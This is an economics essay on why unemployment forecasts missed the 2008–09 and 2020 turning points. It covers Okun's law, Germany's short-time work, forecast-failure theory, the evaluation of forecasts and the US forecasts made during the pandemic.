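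This seems a little too generous, because the remaining gap depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If trend growth was 2 percent a year rather than 3, the two-year gap is about 1.75 points, even with revised output. With the coefficients from the regression above (1.32 and 0.40), it is 1.4 points. Ball and colleagues, also using revised data, estimate an equation that accounts for 4.3 of the 5.5 points by which unemployment rose between late 2006 and late 2009, leaving 1.2.

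Even that result probably makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because they estimated the equation on data that include the Great Recession and measured unemployment against a smoothed long-run level that rises with actual unemployment. Revisions and delays appear to account for at most half of the original 2-point surprise over the two years, leaving roughly 1 to 1.5 points. The unusual productivity growth also remains after the revisions. Gordon and Sayed (2024), in *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, still find that productivity growth moved strongly against the business cycle in 2008–09.

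Some of the remainder may arise because unemployment responds more strongly to output in recessions. Unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2009. Ball and colleagues report that their standard quarterly equation gives a rise of 0.7 points, although their published coefficients seem to give about 1.0. A version that lets this response change during recessions gives 1.3, but a forecaster can use it only if they know that a recession is under way.

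The financial crisis may also have mattered. In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Balakrishnan, Das and Kannan (2010) fitted Okun's law to the 20 years before each of more than 80 recessions in 21 advanced economies. They then used those estimates and the actual path of output to predict unemployment, and compared the predictions with what happened. When a recession came with a financial crisis, unemployment was about 0.7 percentage points higher relative to the prediction than in other recessions. A house price bust had an effect of similar size in a country with an average-sized construction industry. But a regression that combined financial stress, house prices and a measure of shocks to particular industries explained only 12 percent of the variation in the prediction errors.

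None of this would have helped forecasters much in early 2009, because they did not have the revised output figures and could not assume that revisions would make the recession look worse. The Cleveland Fed economists point out that the first figures for the 1973–75 recession showed output falling by 7.5 percent, but later figures showed a fall of only 3.1 percent. The best clue that the early output figures for the 2009 downturn were wrong was probably unemployment itself, which is hardly revised and was rising faster than those figures implied.

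### Why German unemployment barely rose

German output fell by 6.6 percent between the first quarters of 2008 and 2009, compared with a fall of 4.1 percent from peak to trough in the United States. Yet German unemployment rose only from 7.4 to 7.9 percent before falling again (Burda and Hunt, 2011, *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?*). The US regression predicts a rise of about 4 points for a 6.6 percent fall in output. Ball and colleagues calculate that a regression with Germany's own coefficients implied a rise of 2 points over the recession, but unemployment fell by 0.3 points.

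Burda and Hunt break the change in output into its parts. The figures below run from the first quarter of 2008 to the last quarter of 2009, and the last four rows add up to the first.

| Change (approximate %) | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | −2.4 | −5.4 |
| Output per hour | +6.0 | −3.0 |
| Hours per worker | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Share of the labour force in work | −6.1 | +0.4 |
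| Labour force | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Hours per worker fell by nearly as much in the United States as in Germany, so shorter hours are not the main reason for Germany's success, although people often credit them. The big difference was in output per hour, because German firms kept workers they did not fully need while American firms let them go.

Two arrangements made it cheaper for German firms to keep workers. One is short-time work, or *Kurzarbeit*, a century-old scheme. A firm that can document a shortfall in orders applies to the employment office, then cuts hours and pay instead of jobs. The firm pays workers 60 to 67 percent of the net pay they lose, and the unemployment insurance fund reimburses it. The workers still have jobs, so they do not count as unemployed. During the recession the government let firms claim the subsidy for up to 24 months instead of 6, and in some cases paid half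 of the social insurance costs. The hours lost to short-time work in 2009 were equivalent to about 400,000 jobs, or 1 percent of employment, though the scheme probably saved fewer jobs than that.

The other arrangement is the working time account, which 48 percent of German workers had by 2005. An employer can ask for extra hours in busy periods without paying overtime if workers get the time back later at full pay. By 2008, after several good years, many workers had built up large credits. If a firm dismisses a worker who is owed 40 hours, it has to pay for those hours at the overtime rate, but it can settle the debt at her normal wage by giving her a week off. Firms therefore had a reason to use up the credits before laying anyone off, and by then the recovery might be close enough that layoffs were not worth the cost.

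Economists dispute how much these arrangements achieved. Short-time work accounted for 32 percent of the fall in hours per worker between 2008 and 2009, and working-time accounts contributed another 17 percent. But Burda and Hunt find that the total fall in hours was about what past recessions would have predicted, so the accounts seem largely to have replaced other ways of cutting hours, including short-time work. The surprise was that employment barely changed when it should have fallen by about 4 percent. Burda and Hunt attribute 41 percent of the missing job losses to weak hiring before 2008. Employers doubted that the boom would last, so they hired less and had fewer people to dismiss later. Slow wage growth explains perhaps another 20 percent. They cannot explain the remaining 40 percent or so, though they think working-time accounts played a part.

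Timothy Taylor's *How Did Germany Limit Unemployment in the Recession* (Conversable Economist, 2014) discusses another explanation. German employment had been rising steadily since about 2003, which some economists credit to the Hartz reforms of the labour market, and the recession only briefly interrupted that trend. The kind of recession probably mattered too. Germany had no housing bubble, and its output fell because world trade collapsed. An exporter that expects its orders to return has more reason to keep skilled staff than a builder in a housing crash.

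### One coefficient for every country?

Germany is an extreme case, but the coefficient also varies widely among other countries. For 1980 to 2013, Ball and colleagues estimate it at 0.82 in Spain, 0.48 in the United States, 0.36 in Germany and 0.17 in Japan. About a third of Spanish workers were on temporary contracts, which made them easy to let go, while large Japanese firms have a tradition of lifetime employment.

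Even for Germany, the size of the rule's failure is uncertain, because it depends partly on which version of the rule is used. Burda and Hunt relate quarterly changes in unemployment to quarterly changes in output. Their German coefficient is only one fifth the size of the American one, and their equation explains just 7 percent of the variation in German unemployment.

Across 19 advanced economies, the fall in output during the Great Recession was essentially uncorrelated with the rise in unemployment. Ball and colleagues then allowed for each country's own coefficient and for the length of its recession, because a longer recession leaves output further below a rising trend. Okun's law then accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the rise in unemployment. However, Ball and colleagues estimated the coefficients partly from the same recession, so a forecaster in 2008 would have predicted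 the rise less accurately.

The coefficients also change over time. *Labor Markets in the Global Financial Crisis* (Daly, Fernald and colleagues, 2013) followed 15 advanced economies from 1979. At first, a one-point rise in unemployment typically went with an output shortfall of nearly 3 percent. By the early 2000s the shortfall was close to 1 percent and varied much less between countries. After 2007 it rose again to levels last seen in the 1980s, and the differences between countries widened, apparently because governments responded to the crisis in different ways.

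A coefficient fitted to past data reflects the labour laws and subsidies in force over that period, and governments tend to change these during recessions. Germany extended short-time work in 2008 and 2009, and Britain introduced its furlough scheme in 2020. In both cases, forecasters using the old coefficient would have predicted too much unemployment, even with a perfect forecast of output.

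## Why does a regression fitted to past data miss the turn?

Okun's law predicted unemployment poorly in 2009 partly because its coefficient came from a different period. But a regression can miss a turning point even when its coefficients are right. It may extend the latest change by too little, average the unlikely outcome of a recession with the likely outcome of none, pull unemployment back towards a mean that has moved, or apply one coefficient to rises and falls in unemployment that behave differently. These causes are worth separating because a better method could reduce some of the errors but not others.

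### Extending the latest change

The simplest momentum model predicts each quarter's change in unemployment as a fixed fraction b of the change before:

Δu(t+1) = b·Δu(t)

Take b = 0.6, an illustrative value, and suppose unemployment is 5.3 percent after rising by 0.3 points. The model predicts further rises of 0.18 points, then 0.11, then 0.06, and so on. In total they come to

0.3 × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 0.3 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 0.45

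so the forecast levels off at 5.75 percent.

US unemployment was in this position in the second quarter of 2008, when it averaged 5.3 percent, up from 5.0 percent in the first. The table compares the model's forecast with what happened. The last column shows where the forecast would have levelled off if the forecaster had restarted it from each new quarter's figure.

| Quarter | Actual rate (%) | Forecast made in 2008 Q2 (%) | Final level, forecasting from this quarter (%) |
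| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 Q2 | 5.3 | – | 5.75 |
| 2008 Q3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 7.05 |
| 2008 Q4 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 8.25 |
| 2009 Q1 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 10.40 |
| 2009 Q2 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 10.80 |
| 2009 Q3 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 10.05 |
| 2009 Q4 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 10.35 |

By the end of 2009, the original forecast was 4.2 points too low. Professional forecasters hardly did better. In August 2008, the SPF panel forecast 6.0 percent for the third quarter of 2009, 0.3 points above the simple regression's forecast.

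The model can't predict a turn because it always predicts that unemployment will keep moving in the direction it last moved. It also overshoots near the peak because it extends the steep rises of early 2009 just as they are about to end. The worker-flow VAR made a larger error of the same kind when it forecast unemployment above 13 percent.

Raising the coefficient b would not solve the problem. The model would need a b of about 0.94 to forecast the rise from 5.3 to 9.9 percent. But unemployment also rose by 0.3 points in the first quarter of 2001, to 4.2 percent, and with b = 0.94 the model would have forecast an eventual rise to nearly 9 percent, when the actual peak was 6.3 percent.

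### Averaging a recession with its absence

Now suppose a forecaster knows the odds exactly. There is a 15 percent chance that unemployment will rise by 2 points over the next year, and an 85 percent chance that it will fall by 0.2. The average outcome is

0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × (−0.2) = 0.30 − 0.17 = +0.13

A rise of 0.13 points is the best single forecast for keeping squared errors small, even though it is not one of the two possible outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that the mean is the best forecast under squared error, while the median is the best under absolute error. Here the median is a fall of 0.2 points.

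| Forecast change (points) | Average miss | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| +0.13 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| +2.0 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

Forecasting the recession is by far the worst choice on either measure. Most regressions minimise squared errors, so they estimate the mean outcome. In this example, the mean reaches a 1-point rise only when the chance of recession passes 55 percent. Even a correct model will therefore rarely predict a turn.

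The 15 percent is close to what the historical record implies. Dupraz and colleagues found that a typical fall in US unemployment lasted 59 months. If the turn were equally likely in every month, the chance of one within a year would be about 18 percent. Rises lasted 27 months on average, so the same reasoning gives about a 37 percent chance of a peak within a year. After the 2001 recession, the San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* concluded that the onset of a recession is extremely hard to predict while a recovery seems easier. The difference between these two chances may be part of the reason.

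The SPF panellists give both a central growth forecast and the chance that output will fall in a given quarter, so the averaging is visible in their answers. The table combines figures from The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* for February 2008, *Philadelphia Fed Forecast* (2008) for August, and the Philadelphia Fed for the last two surveys.

| Survey | Quarter forecast | Chance that output falls (%) | Central growth forecast (annual rate, %) |
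| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 2008 | 2008 Q1 | 47 | +0.7 |
| Feb 2008 | 2008 Q2 | 43 | +1.3 |
| Aug 2008 | 2008 Q4 | 47 | +0.7 |
| Nov 2008 | 2009 Q1 | 75 | −1.1 |
| Nov 2008 | 2009 Q2 | 49 | +0.8 |
| Feb 2009 | 2009 Q2 | 74 | −1.8 |
| Feb 2009 | 2009 Q3 | 45 | +1.0 |

The central forecast is negative only when the chance of a fall is well above half. In February 2008, panellists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey saw almost even odds of a contraction, but the survey release said that "the forecasters are not predicting a contraction". The Associated Press quoted that line in *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*.

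Forecasters in other countries have a similar record. Naked Capitalism's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* reports that the consensus of private forecasters had predicted none of the 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. According to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019), forecasters are more likely to miss a recession than to predict one that never comes. Averaging would produce that imbalance even if every forecaster knew the true odds of a recession.

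Averaging over possible outcomes can't explain every miss. In October 2007, Federal Reserve policymakers projected unemployment of 4.8 to 4.9 percent for the end of 2009, but it reached 9.9 percent. If they had given that outcome a 15 percent chance and otherwise expected 4.7 percent, their average would have been 5.5 percent. Their projection is consistent with a chance of only about 3 percent, unless they were giving the most likely outcome instead of the average.

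### Returning to an old mean

Recall that an autoregression in levels pulls its forecast towards a fixed mean m. In quarterly data, with r as the persistence coefficient, the forecast is

F(t+h) = m + rʰ·(u(t) − m)

Suppose the mean has moved up by d points and the forecaster hasn't noticed. Unemployment is now heading for m + d, and on average it will reach

(m + d) + rʰ·(u(t) − m − d)

Subtracting the forecast from this gives the average error:

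(1 − rʰ)·d

With r = 0.9, a shift of d = 3 points and a horizon of h = 4 quarters, rʰ is 0.656, so the forecast is too low by (1 − 0.656) × 3, or 1.03 points. The error grows to 1.7 points at eight quarters and approaches 3 points as the horizon lengthens.

The current unemployment rate no longer appears in the formula, so the average forecast error is the same however far unemployment has already risen. The next table shows what happens when the mean shifts from 5 to 8 percent, with no other shocks.

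| Quarters since the shift | Rate then (%) | Forecast for a year later (%) | Actual rate a year later (%) | Error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.03 | +1.03 |
| 4 | 6.03 | 5.68 | 6.71 | +1.03 |
| 8 | 6.71 | 6.12 | 7.15 | +1.03 |
| 12 | 7.15 | 6.41 | 7.44 | +1.03 |

From the second row on, each forecast is wrong in direction as well as size. It predicts that unemployment will fall back towards 5 percent, but unemployment rises. Economists call a chart of such forecasts a hedgehog graph, because the forecast lines stick out from the actual series like spines. *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, by Jennifer Castle and David Hendry for the Economics Observatory, gives the real example of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which kept forecasting that productivity growth would return to its pre-2008 trend long after that trend had ended.

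Re-estimating the mean with the latest data helps only slowly. If a forecaster averages 100 old quarters at 5 percent with 8 new ones at 8 percent, the estimated mean rises to only 5.2 percent.

The size of the error depends heavily on r. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, estimated r at 0.983 a month for Britain, with unemployment returning to about 5 percent in the long run. Their regression has other predictors, but with that coefficient alone, a 3-point shift would cause a one-year error of about 0.6 points, roughly half the error in the example. With r = 1 there is no pull and the error disappears, which is one reason the no-change forecast is hard to beat after a shift. But removing the pull makes the forecast worse when unemployment is about to fall, as the worker-flow VAR's overshoot in 2009 showed.

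### One coefficient for rises and falls

US unemployment rises about twice as fast as it falls, and a standard autoregression cannot reproduce that pattern. Estima's *TAR Models*, a textbook chapter from a statistical software company, fits one to monthly changes in US unemployment from 1960 to mid-2013. The estimates show no obvious problem, but simulated unemployment rises and falls in much the same way. The model is linear, so reversing the sign of every shock turns the whole path upside down. If good and bad shocks of the same size are equally likely, steep rises and steep falls are equally common.

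The estimated coefficient can also be wrong. Suppose that 0.8 of each quarter's change in unemployment carries over into the next quarter while unemployment is rising, but only 0.4 while it is falling. A regression with a single coefficient will estimate a value between the two. The exact value depends on the sample, because least squares weights each quarter by the square of the previous quarter's change.

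A forecaster in May 2007 with data going back to June 1992 would have had 141 months of slowly falling unemployment and only 38 months of rising unemployment, from 3.8 to 6.3 percent. If each swing had gone at a steady pace, the falls would get about 60 percent of the weight, and the coefficient would be

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56

If unemployment has just risen 0.3 points to 5.3 percent, that coefficient gives a final forecast of 5.7 percent. The correct coefficient for a rise, 0.8, gives 6.5 percent.

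A longer sample reduces the problem. In the post-war averages that Dupraz and colleagues report, unemployment falls 69 percent of the time, but rises are so much faster that they get about 68 percent of the weight in the estimate. This gives a coefficient of 0.67 and a forecast of 5.9 percent. Slow declines therefore dominate the estimates in a short, calm sample but probably not in the whole post-war record, though even there a single coefficient understates the rise.

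It is less clear that momentum is stronger during rises. In the monthly model that Xiao and colleagues fitted to past unemployment, the weights on recent changes add up to slightly less after a sharp rise than in quiet periods. The asymmetry may lie mainly in the shocks, with layoffs arriving in bursts, in which case no choice of coefficient would capture it. Castle and colleagues also warn that if a model ignores a shift in the mean, the shift can look like a difference between rises and falls. Still, the misfit seems to make forecasts somewhat worse, since Rothman (1998), in *Forecasting Asymmetric Unemployment Rates*, found that several models with separate rules for different conditions forecast more accurately than a linear one.

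### Clements and Hendry on forecast failure

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed the best-known general explanation of why economic forecasts fail, in books published in 1998 and 1999. They use "forecast failure" to mean that outcomes repeatedly fall well outside the forecaster's stated range, which is a stricter standard than a large error.

Every economic model leaves things out, but they argue that an omission alone does little harm. A model that ignores benefit claims, for instance, will make larger errors, but those errors will still average out to zero as long as the average level of claims stays the same. The forecaster will also know roughly how large the errors are, because the model made similar ones in the past.

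Many changes in coefficients are also fairly harmless. If r drops from 0.9 to 0.7 while the mean stays the same, unemployment returns to the mean faster. The old model's forecast for a year ahead is then 0.83 points too high when unemployment starts 2 points above the mean and 0.83 points too low when it starts 2 points below, so the errors roughly cancel over a full cycle.

The hedgehog table shows that errors from a location shift do not cancel. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the problem affects a wide class of models, including VARs and the general-equilibrium models that many central banks use, because they all return to some built-in average or long-run relationship. Castle and Hendry add that a wrong figure for the starting point acts like a shift, as does a wrong forecast of an outside variable such as the oil price. The early output figures for 2008 gave anyone using Okun's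 law a wrong starting point.

Clements and Hendry then distinguish two kinds of forecast error around a shift. The first occurs in forecasts made before the shift and is unavoidable. The second occurs in later forecasts, when the forecaster keeps using the old mean after the data have moved, and can be avoided.

In 2019, Castle and colleagues' regression for UK unemployment missed by only 0.05 points on average when forecasting one month ahead. In spring 2020 British output collapsed, and the regression predicted a jump in unemployment that the government's furlough scheme largely prevented. Forecasts made in March for the next three months missed by 1.26 points on average. A correction for the lockdown policies, estimated from just one month of data, reduced this only to about 1.0. For forecasts made in April, the same correction cut the average miss from 0.67 to 0.18 points. The researchers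 chose the correction after seeing data up to September, so a forecaster at the time would probably have improved by less. Even so, most of the error was avoidable by April, though not in March.

One objection is that "unforeseen" only means the model did not include the shift, and someone with other information might have seen it coming. Potter's list of misjudgements at the New York Fed, such as the lack of attention to new kinds of mortgage lending, suggests that some of the 2008 shift was foreseeable, at least in outline. The Clements and Hendry account explains only why a regression on past unemployment could not have predicted the shift.

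Adjusting the mean is also risky. Suppose unemployment jumps from 5 to 8 percent. If the mean has moved to 8 and the forecaster keeps the old mean of 5, the one-year forecast (with r = 0.9) is 6.97 percent, which is 1.03 points too low. If the jump was a one-time shock and the forecaster moves the mean to 8, the forecast is 1.03 points too high. In the first quarter or two, a forecaster who adjusts has no particular reason to expect a smaller error than one who waits. Modelling the break explicitly doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. Enders and Prodan (2008), in *Forecasting Persistent Data with Possible Structural Breaks*, found that older methods that ignore breaks often forecast unemployment better.

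### Which misses deserve blame?

No method that relies on past unemployment could have dated the 2007 turn in advance, and even a forecaster who gave sensible odds of a recession would have published a central path without one. Missing the start is therefore weak evidence against a model, much weaker than a run of errors in the same direction. In November 2008 the SPF panel forecast an unemployment rate of 7.4 percent for the second quarter of 2009. It raised this to 8.3 percent in February and 9.1 percent in May, as ForexLive (2009) reported. The actual rate was 9.3 percent. Fresh bad shocks may explain some of these errors, but repeated revisions in the same direction are a reason to suspect that forecasters are adjusting too slowly.

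The public tends to judge forecasters by asking who predicted the last disaster. Lerch and colleagues show why this is a bad test. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a knowable part and an unknowable part. One forecaster used the knowable part perfectly, another always predicted the long-run average, and a third added 2.5 to the first one's forecast, a huge exaggeration given the outcomes' standard deviation of 1.

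| Forecaster | Average miss, all outcomes | Average miss, highest 5% of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerator is by far the worst overall but ranks first if only the extreme cases count. In the 15 percent example, someone who forecasts a 2-point rise every year would likewise look highly skilled after each recession. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if people check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster gains by exaggerating the risk and loses nothing when no disaster comes.

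Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For example, an evaluator would collect all of a forecaster's predictions of a 1-point rise and check whether unemployment rose by about 1 point on average. This matters for judging the forecasts of 2007–09 because people study that period for how badly it turned out. A fair assessment of a method that missed that turn would also count the quiet years in which it correctly predicted no turn.

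One common test of whether a model has broken down compares its average squared error in the period used to fit it with the average afterwards. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) notes that a model can fail this test because the shocks have become larger, even though its coefficients are as good as ever. If typical shocks double in size, the average squared error quadruples. Larger shocks alone would have made a model fitted to the calm two decades before 2007 fail this test in 2008.

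Castle and Hendry write that forecast performance cannot show how good a model is. This seems right for a model built to explain how the economy works, or to estimate what would have happened without a policy such as furlough, but it is too generous to a model built to forecast. If such a model keeps predicting a return to 5 percent unemployment while the actual rate keeps moving away, its user has good reason to change the forecasts, whatever the model's other merits.

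### Should forecasters publish probabilities?

A single-path forecast leaves out most of what a forecaster knows about a turn. In the 15 percent example, "a 15 percent chance of a 2-point rise, otherwise a small fall" is far more useful than "+0.13". A single path also makes it impossible to tell afterwards what went wrong. For the 62 recessions missing from the consensus forecasts, forecasters might have seen a 40 percent chance of recession or almost none.

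Probabilities are especially useful when being unprepared is expensive. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion preparing its benefit system, and this would save $10 billion if unemployment jumped. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a jump exceeds 10 percent. A 15 percent chance justifies the spending, but a minister who sees only a forecast that unemployment will rise by 0.13 points would probably do nothing.

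Scoring can also reward forecasters for giving honest probabilities. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 15 percent, a forecaster who says so gets an average score of 0.13, while saying zero gives 0.15 and saying 50 percent gives 0.25. This works only if someone scores every forecast. If people score only the forecasts made before recessions, the best strategy is to say 100 percent every time.

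The main difficulty with forecast probabilities is that they may be no more accurate than the forecast paths. In May 2008 the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) panel put the chance of falling output in the fourth quarter at 29.9 percent, The Bond Buyer reported, and by August it was still below half. Output shrank that quarter at an annual rate of about 8.5 percent, on current figures. Checking such probabilities takes a very long time because recessions are rare. If the annual risk is 30 percent and each year is independent, the chance of four or fewer recessions in 20 years is still about 24 percent. Four recessions would also be unremarkable if the risk were 15 percent, so two decades of forecasts are barely enough to distinguish a 15 percent risk from a 30 percent one.

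These figures also refer to output, and unemployment can turn at a different time. A more useful number would be the chance that the unemployment rate rises by, say, 1 percentage point or more within a year.

On balance, forecasters should publish both a central path and the chance of a turn, with equal prominence. In practice, they still put the central path first. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), for example, opens with forecasts of 2.1 percent growth and a nearly unchanged path for unemployment.

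An estimate of the chance of a turn would have been most useful in 2007 and early 2008. By that winter, the question was how high unemployment would go, and Congress needed an estimate of the chance that it would reach 9 or 10 percent.

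## How wrong were the forecasts of US unemployment in 2020?

In February 2020, professional forecasters expected US unemployment to stay at about 3.5 percent for the rest of the year. It averaged 13.0 percent in the second quarter. By late March economists had replaced those forecasts, but most of the new ones were too high. Unemployment peaked in April, but the typical forecaster expected another large rise in May. By December it was 6.7 percent, well below the 9 to 11 percent that many forecasters had expected in May and June.

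### Before the shutdown

In February 2020, the SPF panel forecast unemployment of 3.5 or 3.6 percent for every quarter up to early 2021, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020). Panellists put the chance of output falling in the second quarter at 14.9 percent, down from 20.8 percent three months earlier. Output fell faster that quarter than in any other since quarterly records began in 1947.

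The Federal Reserve Board's staff finished their forecast three weeks later, on 6 March, and still expected unemployment to be 3.5 percent at the end of the year. They thought the virus would reduce private hiring by about 20,000 jobs in March and 50,000 a month from April to June. Payrolls actually shrank by 1.4 million jobs in March and 20.7 million in April. The forecast appears in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020), the successor to the Greenbook. The Fed released the 2020 reports in January 2026, along with the meeting transcripts that Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) describes.

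No regression on past US data could have predicted the jump in unemployment in April 2020. In the recessions of 1980–82 and 2008–09, unemployment typically rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a month. In April 2020 it rose by 10.3 points, because government orders and customers' fear had shut down much of the economy at once, which had not happened in the decades the models' data cover.

The evidence useful to forecasters was about the epidemic. By 6 March more than 75 countries had confirmed infections, and the Fed's staff estimated that shutdowns had cut China's first-quarter growth by 14 percentage points, to an annual rate of −8 percent. They assumed that outbreaks elsewhere would be milder, though they called a much worse outcome "quite possible" and modelled some such scenarios. Their forecast was wrong mainly because they misjudged the virus and the response to it, which a better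 model of unemployment would not have corrected.

### Improvised estimates in March and April

In the week ending 21 March, 3.28 million people filed new claims for unemployment benefits, compared with about 210,000 a week in January and February. The following week 6.65 million did. The March unemployment survey covered a week that preceded most of the shutdowns, so the official rate was of little use and economists had to improvise.

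The most alarming estimate came from Miguel Faria-e-Castro of the St. Louis Fed on 24 March. He set out the arithmetic in a post that also appeared as VoxEU's *Back-of-the-Envelope Estimates of Next Quarter's Unemployment Rate* (2020). One colleague had counted 66.8 million workers in occupations at high risk of layoff. Others, using a different method, had counted 27.3 million in jobs that involve close physical contact. Faria-e-Castro took the average, 47.05 million, as the number who would lose their jobs, and added the 5.76 million people who were already unemployed:

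(47.05 + 5.76) / 164.5 = 32.1 percent

where 164.5 million is the labour force. The actual rate for the second quarter was 13.0 percent. The main flaw was to treat everybody in an average of two risk groups as a future layoff. The calculation also left out new hiring, people leaving the labour force and any government support for payrolls, as Faria-e-Castro acknowledged.

He gave a range of 10.5 to 40.6 percent, but these figures seem to leave out people who were already unemployed. Adding them, as the central estimate does, gives 14.0 to 44.1 percent. The low end of this adjusted range, which assumed 17.3 million layoffs, was close to the April rate of 14.7 percent (now revised to 14.8).

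A Chicago Fed economist tried a regression two weeks later, in *Predicting the Unemployment Rate in a Time of Coronavirus* (2020). The economist estimated how monthly changes in unemployment had moved with benefit claims and other job-market data since 1990, then fed in assumed values for April, May and June. The forecast depended heavily on the take-up rate, the share of people losing jobs who claim benefits. This had been about 60 percent in 2017–19 but tends to approach 100 percent in a slump. One version assumed that take-up would follow its path in early 2009, and the other predicted it from job losses.

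| Month (2020) | Take-up as in 2009 (%) | Predicted take-up (%) | Actual rate, as first published (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 14.9 | 11.0 | 14.7 |
| May | 18.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| June | 19.2 | 15.2 | 11.1 |

The first version was almost exactly right for April, but partly by luck. The Chicago Fed assumed that payrolls would shrink by 19.7 million between February and April, and they shrank by 22.1 million. It also assumed that claims would drop below a million a week in May, but about 2 million people still filed in the week ending 23 May. With a slower fall in claims, the two versions gave unemployment rates of 25.8 and 18.2 percent for June, so better information about claims would have made the forecasts worse.

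Claims were a poor guide to the number of unemployed because they count people losing jobs but not people starting them. Between the March and April surveys, 22 million people filed. Adding them to the 7 million already unemployed gives 29 million, or 18 percent of the labour force. But employers hired 5.1 million people in March and 4.0 million in April. Congress had also extended benefits to the self-employed, and most states required them to be refused ordinary benefits before they could apply, which inflated the count. According to the Federal Reserve's staff report of 29 May, by mid-May claims since February had reached 36 million, while payrolls had fallen by about 21 million.

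### Forecasts from worker flows

A forecast based on the flows of people into and out of unemployment was more accurate. In *The Unemployment Cost of COVID-19*, Şahin and Tasci (2020) predicted in May that the unemployment rate would peak that month at about 16 percent and end the year at 7.5 percent. It actually peaked in April at 14.7 percent and ended the year at 6.7 percent.

Şahin, Tasci and Yan (2021), in *Unemployment in the Time of COVID-19*, explain the method. Let p be the monthly rate at which people enter unemployment and q the rate at which they leave it. If both stayed constant, unemployment would settle at

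L = p/(p + q)

Each month it covers a fraction w of the distance to that level, where w = 1 − e^−(p+q), so

u(t+1) = w·L + (1 − w)·u(t)

In March 2020, p was 0.116, more than double the previous record of 0.051. The exit rate q was 0.081, less than 40 percent of the previous low. These values give L = 58.9 percent and w = 0.179. Starting from March's 4.4 percent, the April rate should be

0.179 × 58.9 + 0.821 × 4.4 ≈ 14 percent

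which is close to what happened.

To forecast later months, the economists needed future values of p and q. They estimated p from benefit claims, using a regression in which a 1 percent rise in claims per insured worker goes with a 0.5 percent rise in p. They estimated q from the number of vacancies per unemployed person, assuming that vacancies would halve and stay at that level through June. They also modelled a longer shutdown, in which the unemployment rate peaked at close to 20 percent.

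Şahin and colleagues argue that the forecasts of 25 to 30 percent were never plausible. Even the worst entry and exit rates on record before March, repeated for three months, would have raised unemployment to only about 13 percent by June. This argument is persuasive for the period after the shock, but less so for the shock itself, because March had already broken both records. In early April, ruling out 25 percent meant assuming that the worst would be over within weeks. If the March rates had continued, the same equation would give 22 percent after two months and 29 percent after three.

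Other economists used worker flows and reached a much gloomier conclusion. The San Francisco Fed's *An Unemployment Crisis after the Onset of COVID-19* (2020), dated 18 May, warned that unemployment could stay very high well into 2021 unless hiring reached unprecedented levels. In a longer paper, Valletta and colleagues wrote that the rate could stay in double digits into 2021. The actual rate was 8.4 percent by August 2020. The flow equation helped to organise the problem, but the forecast for the recovery depended on how fast people would leave unemployment, and earlier recessions gave little guidance on that.

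### The May jobs report

The forecast for May was the clearest miss of the year. Şahin and colleagues report that the consensus forecast was an unemployment rate of 19.8 percent, 5.1 points above April. On 5 June, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a rate of 13.3 percent. Groshen writes in *Will the True Unemployment Rate Please Stand Up?* (2020) that the report "surprised pretty much everyone".

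The Federal Reserve's staff were among them. A week before publication, they forecast a rate of 18 percent and a loss of another 4 million jobs. Payrolls instead grew by 2.5 million. The staff had weekly data from the payroll company ADP suggesting that employment might have stopped falling or begun to rise in May, but they weighed this against still extremely high claims. They expected unemployment to fall to 12 percent in June, so they dated the peak only a month late. But the turning point had already passed when they made the forecast, since the survey week for May had ended nearly two weeks earlier.

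A simple momentum model would have matched the consensus. If half of each month's change carries over into the next, as in the changes model used earlier, the forecast for May is 14.7 + 0.5 × 10.3, or 19.9 percent. The match is probably a coincidence, since many forecasters were working from benefit claims, but both forecasts extended a steep rise that had already ended.

### Unemployed people counted as employed

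The published unemployment rates for April and May were almost certainly too low. The household survey asks people who have a job but did not work during the reference week why they were absent. The Census Bureau had told interviewers to record "on layoff" if the employer had closed because of the pandemic. People recorded this way are asked further questions and can then be counted as unemployed on temporary layoff. Many interviewers recorded "other reasons" instead, so the survey counted these people as employed.

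About 620,000 people are absent from work for "other reasons" in a normal April, but 8.1 million were in April 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that the April unemployment rate would have been 19.5 percent if all of the extra 7.5 million were unemployed. It made the same calculation for May, when there were 4.9 million extra absences.

| Month (2020) | Published rate (%) | Rate if all the extra absentees were unemployed (%) | Difference (points) |
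| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 14.7 | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| May | 13.3 | 16.4 | 3.1 |

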